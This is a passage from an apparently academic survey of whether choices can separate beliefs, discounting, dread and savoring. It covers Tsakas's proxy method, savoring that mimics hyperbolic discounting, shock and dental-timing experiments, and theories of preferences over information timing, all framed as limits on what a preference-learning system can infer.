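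*Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2025) uses the example of a woman whose husband is paralysed by Guillain-Barré syndrome and may recover within a year. She is indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. If a dollar is worth the same to her either way, she must think he has a 90 percent chance of recovering. But she might value money much more if he recovers and they can enjoy it together. If a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her in that case, the same indifference means she thinks he has only a 10 percent chance.

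This is the problem of state-dependent utility, and observing more bets does not solve it. Expected utility multiplies each state's probability by the utility of what happens in that state. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, shows that we can replace the probabilities p(s) with any others, q(s), that are positive wherever p(s) is positive, if we multiply the utilities in each state by p(s)/q(s). Each product stays the same, so the new probabilities and utilities imply the same choices.

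One of Salonia's axioms requires people to rank menus of outcomes the same way in every state. The wife satisfies this axiom, since she always prefers more money to less. But as Tsakas points out, people can rank menus the same way in every state even if a dollar is worth more to them in some states than in others. Salonia's prior is therefore unique only if we assume that a dollar is worth the same in every state.

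State-dependent utility could in principle affect the experiments on wishful thinking too, since participants won money for correct answers. But it is unlikely to explain the results with monetary losses. People who have just lost money would normally value a prize more, which would encourage them to bet that they had seen the dangerous pattern, but participants erred in the other direction.

In *Do Bets Reveal Beliefs?* (2017), Baccelli argues that any complete solution must use preferences that extend beyond choices, such as preferences about hypothetical situations. Other theorists had held that choices can be enough, but only if people can influence the event, as a patient does by taking precautions. Baccelli's 2019 paper qualifies both positions. Some people judge each option by the worst of several probabilities they consider possible, so the probabilities they use vary between options.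 A single reweighting of the states may then fail to fit all their choices, which can be enough to identify their beliefs. This assumes that the value of money in a state does not depend on the option, and it does not help with people who maximise expected utility.

### Asking about something else

Tsakas proposes asking the wife about something she has no stake in. Suppose her husband is in a clinical trial without knowing it. She knows that he had a 50 percent chance of getting a new drug and otherwise got a placebo. An experimenter offers her bets on which one he got. Some bets count only if he recovers, and others only if he stays paralysed. Once his health is settled, she no longer cares which treatment he had, so a dollar is worth the same to her whether he got the drug or the placebo, and her bets reveal her beliefs.

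Suppose they show that she thinks he has an 80 percent chance of having had the drug if he recovers, and a 40 percent chance if he does not. These must average out to the 50 percent she was told, which happens only if she gives recovery a 25 percent chance overall:

0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 40% = 50%

Of 100 such husbands, 25 would recover, 20 on the drug and 5 on the placebo. The other 75 would stay paralysed, 30 on the drug and 45 on the placebo. So 5 of the 50 on the placebo would recover, which is 10 percent. Since a placebo changes nothing, this is also the chance of recovery she believed he had before the trial.

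The treatment is what Tsakas calls a proxy. It must meet four conditions:

- The wife does not care about it once she knows her husband's health.
- Some part of it, here the placebo, leaves her original belief unchanged.
- She accepts the stated odds of 50 percent.
- She thinks that it is related to his recovery.

If the first condition holds, her bets can confirm the last, but no bet can confirm the other three. Tsakas compares the proxy to an instrumental variable in statistics, which lets researchers replace an implausible assumption with one that is easier to defend. The method uses ordinary bets but still relies on knowledge about the wife that her bets do not supply, so it does not refute Baccelli's claim.

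If there is no trial, an experimenter can build a proxy by collecting predictions from several doctors and putting a green ball in an urn for each "recovers" and a red ball for each "stays paralysed". The experimenter then adds meaningless balls, half of them green and half red, and draws one ball from the urn. The wife learns its colour and what share of the balls of that colour are real predictions. She is then offered bets on whether the drawn ball is a real prediction, some that apply if her husband recovers and others that apply if he does not. Tsakas concludes that a suitable proxy is essentially always available. But this proxy gives her news about her husband, so someone who avoids such news may refuse to take part.

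The calculation assumes Bayes' rule, which is a more serious difficulty for studying dread. Tsakas (2022) explains in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, an earlier version of the paper, that the calculation can be adjusted for people who update differently, but only with separate data on how they update. Salonia's method works only if people depart from Bayes' rule, so a learner that combined the two methods would also need those data.

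Once the learner knows that the wife's belief is 10 percent, her insurance choice shows that a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her if her husband recovers. Tsakas interprets such weights as the utility of the states themselves. But by Theorem 2 in the 2025 paper, adding any constant to her utility in either state leaves her choices unchanged, so her choices do not show how much she wants him to recover. A wife who would need money for her husband's care might value a dollar more if he stayed paralysed, however badly she wanted him to recover.

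## Does the preferred timing of outcomes separate anticipation from discounting?

When a person knows that an event will happen and only has to pick the date, the odds don't matter and there is no news to avoid. The choice then depends on discounting and on how the person feels while waiting. Both change with the length of the wait, so the preferred date shows only their combined effect.

### How savoring can look like hyperbolic discounting

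Suppose an event worth U is τ weeks away, and until then the person savors or dreads it at a steady κU per week. At a discount rate of ρ, the event itself contributes Ue^(−ρτ). The weeks of anticipation, each discounted for how far off it is, add up to κU(1 − e^(−ρτ))/ρ. Adding the two and dividing by U gives the value of the delayed event relative to an immediate one:

D(τ) = κ/ρ + (1 − κ/ρ)e^(−ρτ)

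In *Why wait?*, Tannira and Bettencourt (2026) derive this formula for a dreaded loss and note that savoring works symmetrically. Loewenstein's model gives the same formula if the fading rate is zero.

Let ρ be 0.10 per week and κ be 0.06. A learner that knows nothing of savoring would look for the single discount rate that explains each value:

| Delay | D(τ) | Discount rate the learner infers, per week |
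|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.96 | 3.9% |
| 5 weeks | 0.84 | 3.4% |
| 10 weeks | 0.75 | 2.9% |
| 25 weeks | 0.63 | 1.8% |
| 100 weeks | 0.60 | 0.5% |

The true rate is 10 percent throughout. The inferred rate is always too low and falls with delay, which is the usual evidence for hyperbolic discounting. (When savoring faded with distance, in the earlier example, the inferred rate rose over longer delays, so even the direction of the error depends on the shape of the feeling.)

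The person's plans reverse too. They prefer a reward of 10 now to 11 in five weeks, which is worth only 9.27 to them now. But they prefer 11 in 25 weeks, worth 6.96, to 10 in 20 weeks, worth 6.54. So they plan to wait for the 11 but take the 10 when the 20 weeks are up, much as Skalse and Abate's gym member goes home. A hyperbolic discounter who gives a reward τ weeks away the weight 1/(1 + 0.03τ) makes the same choices.

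The savorer's reversal comes from the first 20 weeks. Looking forward to 11 instead of 10 during those weeks is worth an extra 0.52 seen from today. The last five weeks of waiting bring a loss of 0.73 when they come, but this is only 0.10 seen from today, so the savorer plans to wait. By week 20 the extra savoring is in the past and only the loss remains, so the savorer no longer wants to wait. Strong savoring makes people put a treat off repeatedly, while weak savoring makes them take it too soon. A learner therefore can't tell from the direction of a reversal whether present bias caused it.

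Doubt about being paid can produce the same curve. Suppose someone neither savors nor discounts, but thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the payer is sound and a 40 percent chance that it is failing, at a rate of 10 percent a week. The chance of getting paid after τ weeks is then 0.6 + 0.4e^(−0.1τ), which equals D(τ). If the payer is still in business at week 20, the person is 92 percent sure that it is sound, values a payment of 11 in five weeks at 10.64, and sticks to the plan. Asking the same people again can therefore separate doubt from savoring, but it can't separate savoring from present bias.

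If κ is larger than ρ, D(τ) rises with delay. With κ at 0.15, an event five weeks away counts 1.20 times as much as an immediate one, and the ratio approaches 1.5 at longer delays. Neither a positive discount rate nor the hyperbolic formula can make D(τ) rise. So if a person accepts more pain to have it sooner, neither can explain the choice, provided that the pain brings no relief or other benefit the person could be impatient for.

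When κ is below ρ, the learner has to rely on the formula for D(τ). If D(τ) has exactly the form above, two delays are enough to recover both ρ and κ, because (1 − D(10))/(1 − D(5)) equals 1 + e^(−5ρ). In the example this ratio is 1.607, so ρ is 0.10, and κ follows. But, as with the patient's dates, a discount curve that can take any shape would fit just as well with κ at zero.

### Using one discount rate for everything

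A learner can do better by comparing outcomes. Suppose it insists that a person has one discount rate for kisses, shocks and bills. Any difference between two curves must then come from κ, and the gap between them has to widen with delay in a fixed way:

D_A(τ) − D_B(τ) = (κ_A − κ_B)(1 − e^(−ρτ))/ρ

If the learner also knew of an outcome so dull that its κ was zero, it could estimate ρ directly from that outcome's curve, and then estimate κ for every other outcome from that outcome's own curve. Money seems the obvious candidate, but people can save and borrow, so their choices about money may reflect interest rates more than ρ. Losing money also may not be dull.

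Sun, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Waiting is painful*, asked 329 students to choose between gaining a sum now and gaining the same sum later, or between losing it now and losing it later. The sums ran from 10 to 10,000 yuan and the delays from three days to a year. The students picked the later date in 4.9 percent of choices about gains and the earlier date in 41.0 percent of choices about losses, although paying early forgoes interest. The length of the delay made no detectable difference.

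The 41 percent who chose the earlier date need not have felt dread, since students who did not care when they paid would have chosen it half the time. The results for other events are harder to explain by indifference. Sun and colleagues asked another 194 students whether they would rather have something bad happen now or later, where "later" was a week for some and a year for others. More than 60 percent chose now for a hornet sting, looking foolish in front of classmates, expulsion from a club and a poor performance in a competition. About 55 percent chose now for losing 100 yuan, which is too close to half to rule out chance.

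A learner could still fit all this by giving each person one discount rate for gains, another for losses and a third for stings. Ruling that out means assuming that each person has a single rate for all outcomes, and Armstrong and Mindermann say a learner cannot avoid assumptions of this kind. This assumption is reasonable if a discount rate is supposed to measure how much someone cares about the future, but data on when people prefer outcomes to happen cannot prove it.

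### Paying to have pain sooner

A choice between identical events is a weak test because people lose nothing by answering at random. Researchers can strengthen the test by making the earlier option worse.

Berns and colleagues (2006), in *Neurobiological substrates of dread*, scanned people's brains while they waited for electric shocks to the skin, with no choices to make. The researchers later let the same people choose, and some preferred a stronger shock to a longer wait. In the earlier scans, activity in the rear part of the brain's pain network had risen faster in these "extreme dreaders" as the shock approached than in people who dreaded mildly.

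This matters for identification because the scans provide evidence separate from choices. A very impatient person and a very fearful one might choose the same dates, but the wait itself should be unpleasant only if dread explains the choice. However, the link is a correlation between people, and Berns and colleagues interpret the activity partly as attention to the coming sensation, which need not feel as bad as dread, rather than simply as fear or anxiety.

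Besides asking the dental questions described at the start, Story and colleagues ran an experiment in which people received the shocks they chose. In each of two sessions, 35 people made 95 choices between five-second trains of shocks. The trains differed in the number of shocks and in their delay, which ranged from 4 to 51 rounds, or up to about 15 minutes. The earlier option had more shocks in half the choices and the later option had more in the other half, so someone who cared only about the number of shocks would pick the later option half the time.

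Two people turned out not to mind the shocks. The other 33 picked the later option only 29 percent of the time, and on about a third of all choices they took the larger number of shocks. Eight of them chose the earlier option every single time. Story and colleagues sorted the remaining 25 by how their choices changed with delay:

- 12 increasingly preferred the earlier shocks.
- 4 preferred the later ones, as ordinary discounting predicts.
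- 2 preferred earlier shocks over short delays but later ones over long delays.
- 7 showed no preference about timing.

Even the seven people in the last group chose carefully. They took the smaller number of shocks 88 percent of the time, so noise does not explain their indifference to the date.

### How dread grows with the wait

Story and colleagues then compared several models of how the wait adds to the pain. They scored each with the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The table shows how far each model fell short of the best one (a larger number is worse):

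| Model | Real shocks | Dental appointments |
|---|---|---|
| Dread that rises as the pain approaches | 0 | 0 |
| The same dread at every moment | 299 | 79 |
| A fixed cost for any delay | 620 | 382 |
| No effect of timing | 988 | 755 |
| Discounting without dread | 1,112 | 748 |

A model with only discounting did badly, and for real shocks it did worse than a model in which timing had no effect. The dental appointments ranged from today to 237 days away, and the scenario ruled out any toothache in the meantime, so impatience for relief doesn't easily explain the choice of early dates.

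The evidence on the shape of dread is weaker than the table suggests. In the winning model, dread at each moment is proportional to the discounted value of the coming pain, and people weight all those moments equally when they choose. Total dread is therefore κU(1 − e^(−ρτ))/ρ. This is D(τ) again, the same total as for steady dread whose later moments people discount. The steady dread that lost to the winning model was undiscounted. Someone whose dread grows as the pain approaches would therefore choose the same dates, at every delay, as someone who discounts steady dread.

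A researcher could separate these two people by offering a pill that removes dread for one day of the wait. The person whose fear builds up would take it on the last day, and the other would take it at once. Story and colleagues cite experiments in which heart rate and skin conductance rose roughly exponentially as an expected shock drew near, which favours the view that dread builds up.

The same curve fitted waits of minutes and waits of months, so the rate at which dread levels off, κ, depends on the range of dates people have in mind. Even with a perfect formula, a learner cannot use a κ estimated from laboratory shocks to predict how a clinic patient will feel about an event next month.

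The wording of the choice also affects which timing people prefer. In one session Story and colleagues described the shocks as additions to a low baseline, and in the other as reductions from a maximum. The shocks were the same, but people chose the earlier option in 73.7 percent of choices with the first description and 67.3 percent with the second. The difference appeared mainly in people who showed dread. A learner that infers preferences from the dates people choose would therefore partly pick up the effect of the wording.

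### Why savoring is harder to see than dread

Most people want good things now, but this doesn't necessarily mean that savoring is rare or weak. *Impatience and Savoring vs. Dread* (Hardisty and Weber, 2020), which reports 3 main studies and 12 supplementary ones, suggests that people looking forward to something good enjoy imagining it but dislike waiting for it, and that the two feelings largely cancel out. When the event is bad, people dislike both imagining it and waiting for it, so the two feelings add up.

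We can put this into the formula by splitting κ. Suppose imagining an event, pleasant or unpleasant, is worth 0.05 of its value per week, and waiting is itself unpleasant by 0.03 per week. The waiting offsets some of the pleasure of imagining a good event, so κ is 0.05 − 0.03 = 0.02, and it adds to the dread of a bad event, so κ is 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.08. With ρ at 0.10, a reward ten weeks away keeps 49 percent of its value, while a loss ten weeks away keeps 87 percent of its badness. Economists call this difference the sign effect. A learner that ignored the unpleasantness of waiting would conclude that people care more about future losses than future gains, even though in this example they discount both at the same rate and imagine both equally vividly.

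"Impatience" here means a feeling during the wait, a kind of anticipatory utility, rather than a low weight on the future. It still lowers the value of a delayed reward, as a higher ρ does, so a learner that observes only dates cannot infer how much savoring is also present. Researchers can ask people directly. In *Waiting for Merlot*, Kumar (2020) asked people who were planning to buy an experience or an object to rate whether their anticipation felt more like impatience or excitement, on a scale from −4 to 4.

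Survey data also suggest that dread is the stronger feeling. Dawson and Johnson (2026), in *Asymmetric Anticipatory Emotions and Economic Preferences*, used a British panel that asked 13,969 people, year after year, how they felt, whether they were better or worse off than a year ago, and whether they expected to be better or worse off a year from now. They compared each person's well-being in different years, on a 36-point scale:

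| | Better off | Worse off |
|---|---|---|
| Expected for next year | +0.09 | −0.58 |
| Already happened | +0.52 | −1.06 |

Actual losses moved well-being about twice as much as actual gains, while expected losses moved it about six times as much as expected gains. Standard estimates of loss aversion would predict a ratio of about two in both cases, so Dawson and Johnson conclude that dread is a stronger emotion than savoring. The ratio of six is rough because the effect of expected gains is small, with a margin of error running from 0.03 to 0.16. A bad year could also make people both unhappy and pessimistic about their finances.

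Dawson and Johnson then estimated the gap between dread and savoring for each person and compared it with a later measure of patience. Among 4,173 people, those with a gap one standard deviation larger scored about one point lower on a 100-point patience scale. With controls for personality, loss aversion and circumstances, the difference was 0.6 points. Dawson and Johnson stress that these results are correlational.

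The direction of the association may seem odd, because dread makes people treat a certain loss as if they discounted it very little. But many real decisions mix possible gains with possible losses. Dawson and Johnson give the example of a coin toss to win or lose $100 that takes place after three periods. If each period of anticipation adds 5 percent of an outcome's value, and dread counts twice as much as savoring, the person would be indifferent between this toss and an immediate one that pays $85 for a win and costs $100 for a loss. The person gives up $15 of the prize to avoid the wait, even though nothing in the example involves discounting. A learner would therefore infer impatience from this person's gambles but the opposite from their dental appointments.

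The study does not test that prediction, because no participant chose a date. Its patience score came from ten statements about topics such as healthy eating, spending money wisely and putting off chores. The score correlates in the expected directions with saving, smoking and obesity, but some of its items measure self-control, which a learner needs to tell apart from dread.

### Does more dread mean earlier dates?

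If dread causes people to choose early dates, raising the dread should make the dates earlier. In the formula, making the event worse does not make the preferred date earlier, because U multiplies both the event and the dread and cancels out of D(τ). A person who wants a small pain today should also want a large one today. With Boltzmann noise, though, more people should choose today when the pain is large, since the stakes are higher.

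Sun and colleagues found the reverse. They asked 234 students to mark when they would like to suffer a certain pain, on a line running from now to a year from now. For an injection, 54 percent marked the start of the line, compared with 27 percent for a tooth extraction. In a similar study with 259 students, 46 percent wanted to lose 10 yuan immediately, but only 11 percent chose this for a loss of 10,000 yuan. A learner that used early dates as its measure of κ would estimate that people dread injections more than extractions.

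The students' explanations suggest that the formula leaves out some reasons for delay. Between the injection and the extraction, dread fell from 55 to 38 percent of the reasons they gave for their timing, while mental preparation rose from 4 to 18 percent and simply wanting to keep the pain away rose from 4 to 20 percent. For money, the reason that grew most was not having enough of it yet. People may well dread the worse event more, but their reasons for delaying it may grow even faster. Unlike D(τ), Baucells and Bellezza's model, in which people get used to an event while they wait for it, can account for some of this.

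Sun and colleagues also tried to change people's dread of an event without changing the event itself. They told 138 students to imagine that a dentist would pull out a wisdom tooth in five days without an anaesthetic. Every student copied out two passages about the wait, one about lying awake and growing more afraid, and the other about enjoying the remaining days, getting ready, and hoping that the dentist would cancel. Half copied the frightening passage first, because earlier research had found that people give more weight in their choices to the reasons they consider first.

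Among the 126 students who had read the instructions carefully, those who began with the frightening passage expected a more unpleasant wait, as intended (7.48 versus 6.65 on a nine-point scale). They also leaned more towards "now" for all five bad events from the earlier experiment. The difference was statistically significant for losing 100 yuan, looking foolish and getting a bad grade, but not for the hornet sting or the expulsion.

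This is the closest thing to a causal test of dread, but it is not a strong one. Only the result for the 100 yuan would survive a standard correction for testing five events, and the sting, the event most like having a tooth pulled, showed no clear effect. The comforting passage also said outright that it would be better if the pain came a day later, so students who copied it first may have picked up an argument for delay without feeling any less dread. All the choices were also hypothetical.

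Giving people control over the date may be a better way to vary dread. In a pilot for *A neuro-computational account of procrastination behavior*, people chose fixed dates for tiring tasks and preferred dates that were neither very soon nor very late. When the main experiment presented the delays as deadlines, people preferred longer delays. The paper suggests that dread depends less on how unpleasant a task is than on knowing that it will happen at a set time.

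Another explanation is that a later deadline still lets people do the task on the first day. Someone who dreads the task could ask for the latest deadline and finish that same afternoon. A learner that treats the deadline as the preferred date would wrongly infer that this person wants to put the task off, so it also needs to record when people do the task.

### What household spending can reveal

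Laboratory studies concern single events, but economists have also looked for anticipation in ordinary spending. They use revealed-preference tests, which do not assume a particular formula for utility. Such a test checks whether any utility functions of a given general kind could have produced a household's purchases at the prices it faced. If none could, the model fails for that household.

Cosaert and Potoms (2024), in *Intertemporal Consumption with Anticipating, Remembering, and Experiencing Selves*, applied tests of this kind to a year of quarterly spending by Spanish households. In their model, a purchase can give pleasure before, during and after the event, and the pleasure beforehand grows with the time left to look forward to it. The model separates these motives by when people spend despite high prices:

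- A household that savors has a reason to put its treats late in the year, after a long wait. Heavy spending at high prices near the end therefore fits savoring.
- A household that values memories has a reason to put them early, so that it has longer to remember them. Heavy spending at high prices near the start fits this motive.
- A household that cares only about the moment fits neither pattern.

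Memory can therefore pass for impatience, since both favour having the good dinner in January.

The version with anticipation but no memory could account for about two-thirds of the data. The version with both could account for nearly all of it, but it is so flexible that it would be hard for any household to fail its test. Among the households that passed the anticipation test, the largest increases in spending towards the end of the year were on restaurants, cinemas, recreation and long-distance travel, which one would expect people to look forward to.

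Cosaert and Potoms conclude that time inconsistency is "not strictly needed" to explain the spending. Their basic model does produce reversals, because the time left for savoring shrinks as the date approaches. They remove these reversals by assuming that the household gives more weight to anticipation as the year goes on, by just enough to keep the plan consistent. The result shows that a consistent household with a taste for savoring could have spent its money this way, but it does not rule out that a household with present bias could have done the same.

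Crawford and Polisson (2013), in *Testing for Intertemporal Nonseparability*, reach a more discouraging result when they compare anticipation with habit formation, in which what people enjoy today depends on what they consumed before. Suppose a family eats at home for a month and then has a lavish holiday. The plain month may have made the holiday feel more luxurious (habit), or the coming holiday may have made the plain month more bearable (anticipation).

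Crawford and Polisson prove that, without assumptions about the shape of utility, any finite record of prices, interest rates and purchases that fits one model also fits the other. The proof is a matter of relabelling. Let x_t be what the family consumes in period t, and let β be its discount factor. If habits reach back one period, the family maximises the sum of

β^(t−1) u(x_t, x_(t−1))

Let v(x_t, x_(t+1)) = βu(x_(t+1), x_t). A family that looks one period ahead and has the utility function v adds up the same terms as before. The only difference is that we credit the pleasure from each pair of neighbouring months to the earlier month instead of the later one. The equivalence also holds at the start and end of the record, because nobody observes what the family consumed outside it and we can choose those amounts as the proof requires.

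The theorem applies to people with stable tastes, exponential discounting, perfect foresight and free access to credit. Crawford and Polisson list several ways to avoid its conclusion, such as making stronger assumptions about the shape of utility or using data that include the beginning and end of a consumer's plans. The equivalence also does not hold when habits build up into a lasting stock, as an addiction might.

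The Spanish study avoids this problem through its definition of savoring. In Crawford and Polisson's version of anticipation, the coming holiday can change how much the family enjoys tonight's dinner. Cosaert and Potoms instead treat savoring as a separate pleasure that adds to the total without changing how much the family enjoys dinner. This assumption allows them to detect savoring from spending, but the spending data cannot confirm the assumption itself. Cosaert and Potoms also note that a person who finds it painful to remember past treats would postpone them too, which has almost the same implications for the test.

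The theorem should carry more weight than the Spanish result in deciding whether dates can identify anticipation. The Spanish result shows that a model with savoring can describe the spending of many households, but by the theorem, a good fit does not single out savoring without some assumption about how savoring works. A researcher could check that assumption by asking the same households which purchases they had looked forward to, and for how long.

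## Do choices about when and how to learn separate the explanations?

Letting people choose only when or how they find out about an event, while keeping the event, its odds and its date fixed, is a cleaner test than letting them choose the event's date. The patient's request to hear the test result in four weeks is a choice of this kind.

When news has no use, a learner that assumes people's rewards depend only on states of the world predicts that they will split evenly between the options. So if a large majority picks one option, or people give up money for it, they must care about their beliefs or about how the uncertainty resolves.

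Several theories predict such tastes. *The Thrill of Gradual Learning* (Gul, Natenzon and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment simple enough to show how the theories differ. A student picks one of three boxes, knowing that one of them holds $10. The experimenter opens the boxes one at a time, a minute apart, and the student chooses when their own box is opened. If it is opened first, the student learns the outcome at once. If it is opened last, the student learns gradually, because an empty first box raises their chance of winning from 1/3 to 1/2, while finding the prize there means they have lost.

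In another version, two of the boxes hold $10. An empty first box means the student has won, and a full one lowers the chance of winning from 2/3 to 1/2. The wait is two minutes in every case.

### What six theories predict

David Kreps and Evan Porteus published the first model of this kind in 1978. If the prize is worth 1 and p₁ is the chance of winning after the first piece of news, an option's value is the average of φ(p₁), where φ rises from 0 to 1. With one prize, opening your own box first tells you everything at once and is worth 1/3, while gradual news is worth ⅔φ(½). A person with φ(p) = p² values gradual news at 0.17, so they want their own box opened first. A person with φ(p) = √p values it at 0.47, so they want their box opened last. In general, people with a convex φ want news early, and people with a concave φ want it late. With two prizes, the choice again depends only on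 whether φ(½) is below ½, so each person should choose the same way in both versions.

In Caplin and Leahy's model, the feeling about a belief, a(p₁), takes the place of φ. With a single date for news, the two models have the same formula and differ only in interpretation, so we can't tell them apart from choices.

*Random Evolving Lotteries and Intrinsic Preference for Information* (Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer, 2020) describes a choice that could separate the explanations. A patient will get the result of a genetic screening on the afternoon of October 15, but the screening works only in people with a certain enzyme. The patient can test for the enzyme on October 8 or on the morning of October 15. The enzyme result gives no information about the patient's health until the screening result arrives, so someone who cares only about beliefs about their health is indifferent between the dates.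 Kreps and Porteus's model allows a preference between the dates, but it requires anyone who is indifferent about when the enzyme test happens to be indifferent about getting both results early. A patient who wants both results early but doesn't mind when the enzyme test happens would therefore refute it.

David Dillenberger's 2010 theory describes people who want all the news at once but do not care when it comes. Disappointment can produce this preference. Suppose a person gives double weight to disappointing outcomes, so that a chance p of the prize is worth p/(2 − p). A 1/3 chance is then worth 0.20 if they learn everything at once. With gradual news, they have a 2/3 chance of reaching even odds, which are worth 1/3 to them. Gradual news is worth only 0.17 overall, because the double weight applies to the chance of losing at the first box and again to the chance of losing later.

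Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin proposed in 2009 that people feel changes in their beliefs as gains and losses, and that a fall hurts λ times as much as an equal rise pleases, with λ above 1. Under Bayes' rule, average rises and falls are equal, so with two outcomes the expected value of news is

−½(λ − 1) × the expected total movement of the belief

With either one or two prizes, the belief moves by 0.44 on average if the student learns everything at once and by 0.56 if the news comes gradually. These people therefore want all the news at once. They also prefer it early or are indifferent to its timing, because changes close to the outcome matter to them at least as much as earlier ones.

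Jeffrey Ely, Alexander Frankel and Emir Kamenica suggested in 2015 that people enjoy such movement in their beliefs. In their model, surprise grows with the size of each change in belief, and suspense grows with the expected size of the next change. They apply a concave function to the squared change, and if that function is a square root, surprise is proportional to total movement. Someone who loves surprise then ranks the options in the opposite order to someone with Kőszegi and Rabin's preferences. Suspense is also higher with gradual news, at 0.57 compared with 0.47.

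Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer's own theory of "evolving lotteries" gives extra weight to the best and worst moments of the wait. The value of a sequence of beliefs is

(1 − θ_h − θ_l) × average of v(p) + θ_h × v(highest p) + θ_l × v(lowest p)

With one prize, gradual news means that some losers reach even odds before they learn they have lost. This raises the average peak from 0.56 to 0.61 and doesn't change the low points, so if v is linear, a person prefers gradual news if θ_h is positive. With two prizes, gradual news doesn't change the peaks, but some winners fall to even odds before they learn they have won. A person prefers it only if θ_l is negative. Under this theory, unlike the other five, a person can therefore choose gradual news in one version and immediate news in the other.

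### Two mentors and a table of predictions

People can also choose which outcome to learn more about. In *Intrinsic Information Preferences and Skewness*, Masatlioglu, Orhun and Raymond (2023) imagine a researcher who has submitted a paper to a journal and can ask one of two mentors about its chances. Paul gives a thumbs-up only when he is quite certain the paper will succeed, while Nell gives a thumbs-down only when she is quite certain it will fail.

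Suppose the journal will accept 50 of 100 such papers. Paul praises 25 of those 50 and no others. A paper he praises is certain to be accepted, and any other paper has a 25/75, or 33 percent, chance. Nell criticizes 25 of the 50 papers that will be rejected and no others. A paper she criticizes is certain to be rejected, and any other paper has a 67 percent chance of acceptance. The posterior chance of acceptance has the same variance with either mentor, but it is positively skewed with Paul, who can give conclusive good news, and negatively skewed with Nell, who can give conclusive bad news.

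| Theory | All now or all later | All now or gradually | Good-news or bad-news skew | Dependence on the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounting alone | Indifferent | Indifferent | Indifferent | None |
| Kreps and Porteus | Now if φ is convex, later if concave | Now if φ is convex, gradually if concave | Good-news if the slope of φ is convex | Possible, but the same choice between "now" and "gradually" with one prize and two |
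| Caplin and Leahy | As above, with a for φ | As above | As above | As above |
| Dillenberger | Indifferent | Now | Depends on the version | None |
| Kőszegi and Rabin | Now, or indifferent | Now | Indifferent at even odds | None |
| Ely, Frankel and Kamenica | Indifferent | Usually gradually | Indifferent at even odds | The same choice with one prize and two |
| Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer | Now if v is convex, later if concave | Depends on θ_h and θ_l | With linear v, good-news if θ_h + θ_l is negative | Can choose gradual news with one prize and immediate news with two |

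### Levels of belief or changes in belief?

Dillenberger and Raymond (2020), in *Additive-Belief-Based Preferences*, show how several of these theories relate. Let p₀ be the prior, p₁ the belief after the news and x the outcome. They study preferences of the form

V = E[u(x)] + E[ν₁(p₀, p₁)] + E[ν₂(p₁, x)]

In a belief-change model such as Kőszegi and Rabin's, ν₁ depends on both the old belief and the new one, whereas in a belief-level model such as Caplin and Leahy's, it depends only on the new one. Belief-level models are therefore a special case of the general form, and a learner can test whether that special case is enough.

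It always is if the prior never varies. With p₀ fixed, everything that the news can change depends only on p₁, so we can call it a(p₁) and treat it as a feeling about levels. For example, take someone who dislikes total movement and starts at even odds. The matching belief-level function is

a(q) = −|q − ½| − 2q(1 − q)

The function equals −0.5 at beliefs of 0, ½ and 1, and −0.625 at beliefs of ¼ and ¾. At even odds, a person with this function makes the same choices as the person who dislikes movement.

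When the prior is ¼, the two people choose differently. The person who dislikes movement still doesn't care whether all the news comes now or later, because the expected movement is 0.375 either way. The belief-level person gets −0.5 with full news and −0.625 without it, so they want the news now.

Dillenberger and Raymond prove that no belief-level model can produce a strict taste for one-shot news together with indifference about when it arrives. If a person is indifferent between full news and no news at every prior, then a(p) must be a straight line between a(0) and a(1). A linear a(p) has no effect on choices between signals, so this person has no taste for one-shot news either. A taste for early news, however, fits both kinds of model.

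### Waiting for electric shocks

In *Beliefs and Utility*, Falk and Zimmermann (2016) tested several of these predictions with 376 people in Bonn. Participants picked five sealed envelopes from ten, and the number of red cards inside determined whether they would get a series of 30 painful shocks 15 minutes later. Some participants chose between seeing all five cards immediately and seeing them all after 12 minutes. Others chose between seeing all the cards immediately and seeing one every three minutes. A separate group wanted €8.30 on average to undergo the shocks, so the news concerned something people minded.

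| Choice | Situation | People | Chose all the news now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now or in 12 minutes | Nothing to do while waiting | 92 | 76% |
| Now or in 12 minutes | Quiz before the choice only | 30 | 80% |
| Now or in 12 minutes | Quiz also during the wait | 30 | 48% |
| All now or card by card | Nothing to do while waiting | 93 | about 90% |

Discounting, Dillenberger's theory and the basic suspense model all predict indifference, and the 76 percent in the first row is strong evidence against it. Most of these people resemble the earlier patient whose dread grew with the square root of the risk and who phoned for the result that day.

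The last row is evidence that people have feelings about changes in their beliefs. Seeing the cards one by one delays the news, but by less than waiting for all of them. People who generally prefer late news should therefore choose to see the cards one by one, while those who prefer early news should choose to see them all at once. If preferences about timing were the only motive, about 76 percent should have chosen all the cards at once. The actual share was significantly higher, as Kőszegi and Rabin predict, whereas a love of suspense would have lowered it.

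Studies have not found an aversion to piecemeal news as consistently as a preference for early news. *Clumped or Piecewise?*, a 2015 study by Zimmermann, found no aversion to piecemeal news about money. The abstract of *Attention and Dread* (2023), the published version of the Bonn study, reports the findings on early news and attention but does not mention piecemeal news.

Falk and Zimmermann also varied the chance of shocks from below 1 percent to above 99 percent. At every level, at least 73 percent wanted early news, so there was no sign that the prior matters. But the extreme odds are a weak test, because a person who is already 99 percent sure has little left to learn.

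None of the six theories explains why fewer people wanted early news when they had a general-knowledge quiz to answer during the wait. The share fell from 80 to 48 percent, although the shocks, the odds and the dates were the same. Falk and Zimmermann's explanation is that news of a shock draws people's attention to it, so getting the news later lets them think about something else. A learner that inferred a patient's preferences from quiet afternoons in a waiting room could therefore deliver bad news too early on a busy working day.

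### The mentor most people prefer

Masatlioglu and colleagues tested tastes for skewed news by giving 700 people in Michigan an even chance of winning $10. The experimenter rolled a die and covered it with a cup, and participants waited about half an hour to see it. While they waited, a computer with access to the result could give them a clue. Each person chose between two kinds of clue and then said how many cents they would need to switch to the other.

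Of 79 people offered full news or a meaningless clue, 70 percent chose full news. Of 78 people offered Paul's clue or Nell's, 79 percent chose Paul's. In two comparisons with less decisive clues, the corresponding shares were 67 and 74 percent. On average, people valued Paul's clue 20.5 cents more than Nell's, and full news 7.6 cents more than none. In a second experiment with 250 people, between 67 and 81 percent preferred the good-news skew. *A Computational Reproduction of "Intrinsic Information Preferences and Skewness"* (Gauriot, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reproduced the results from the original data and confirmed them with other statistical tests.

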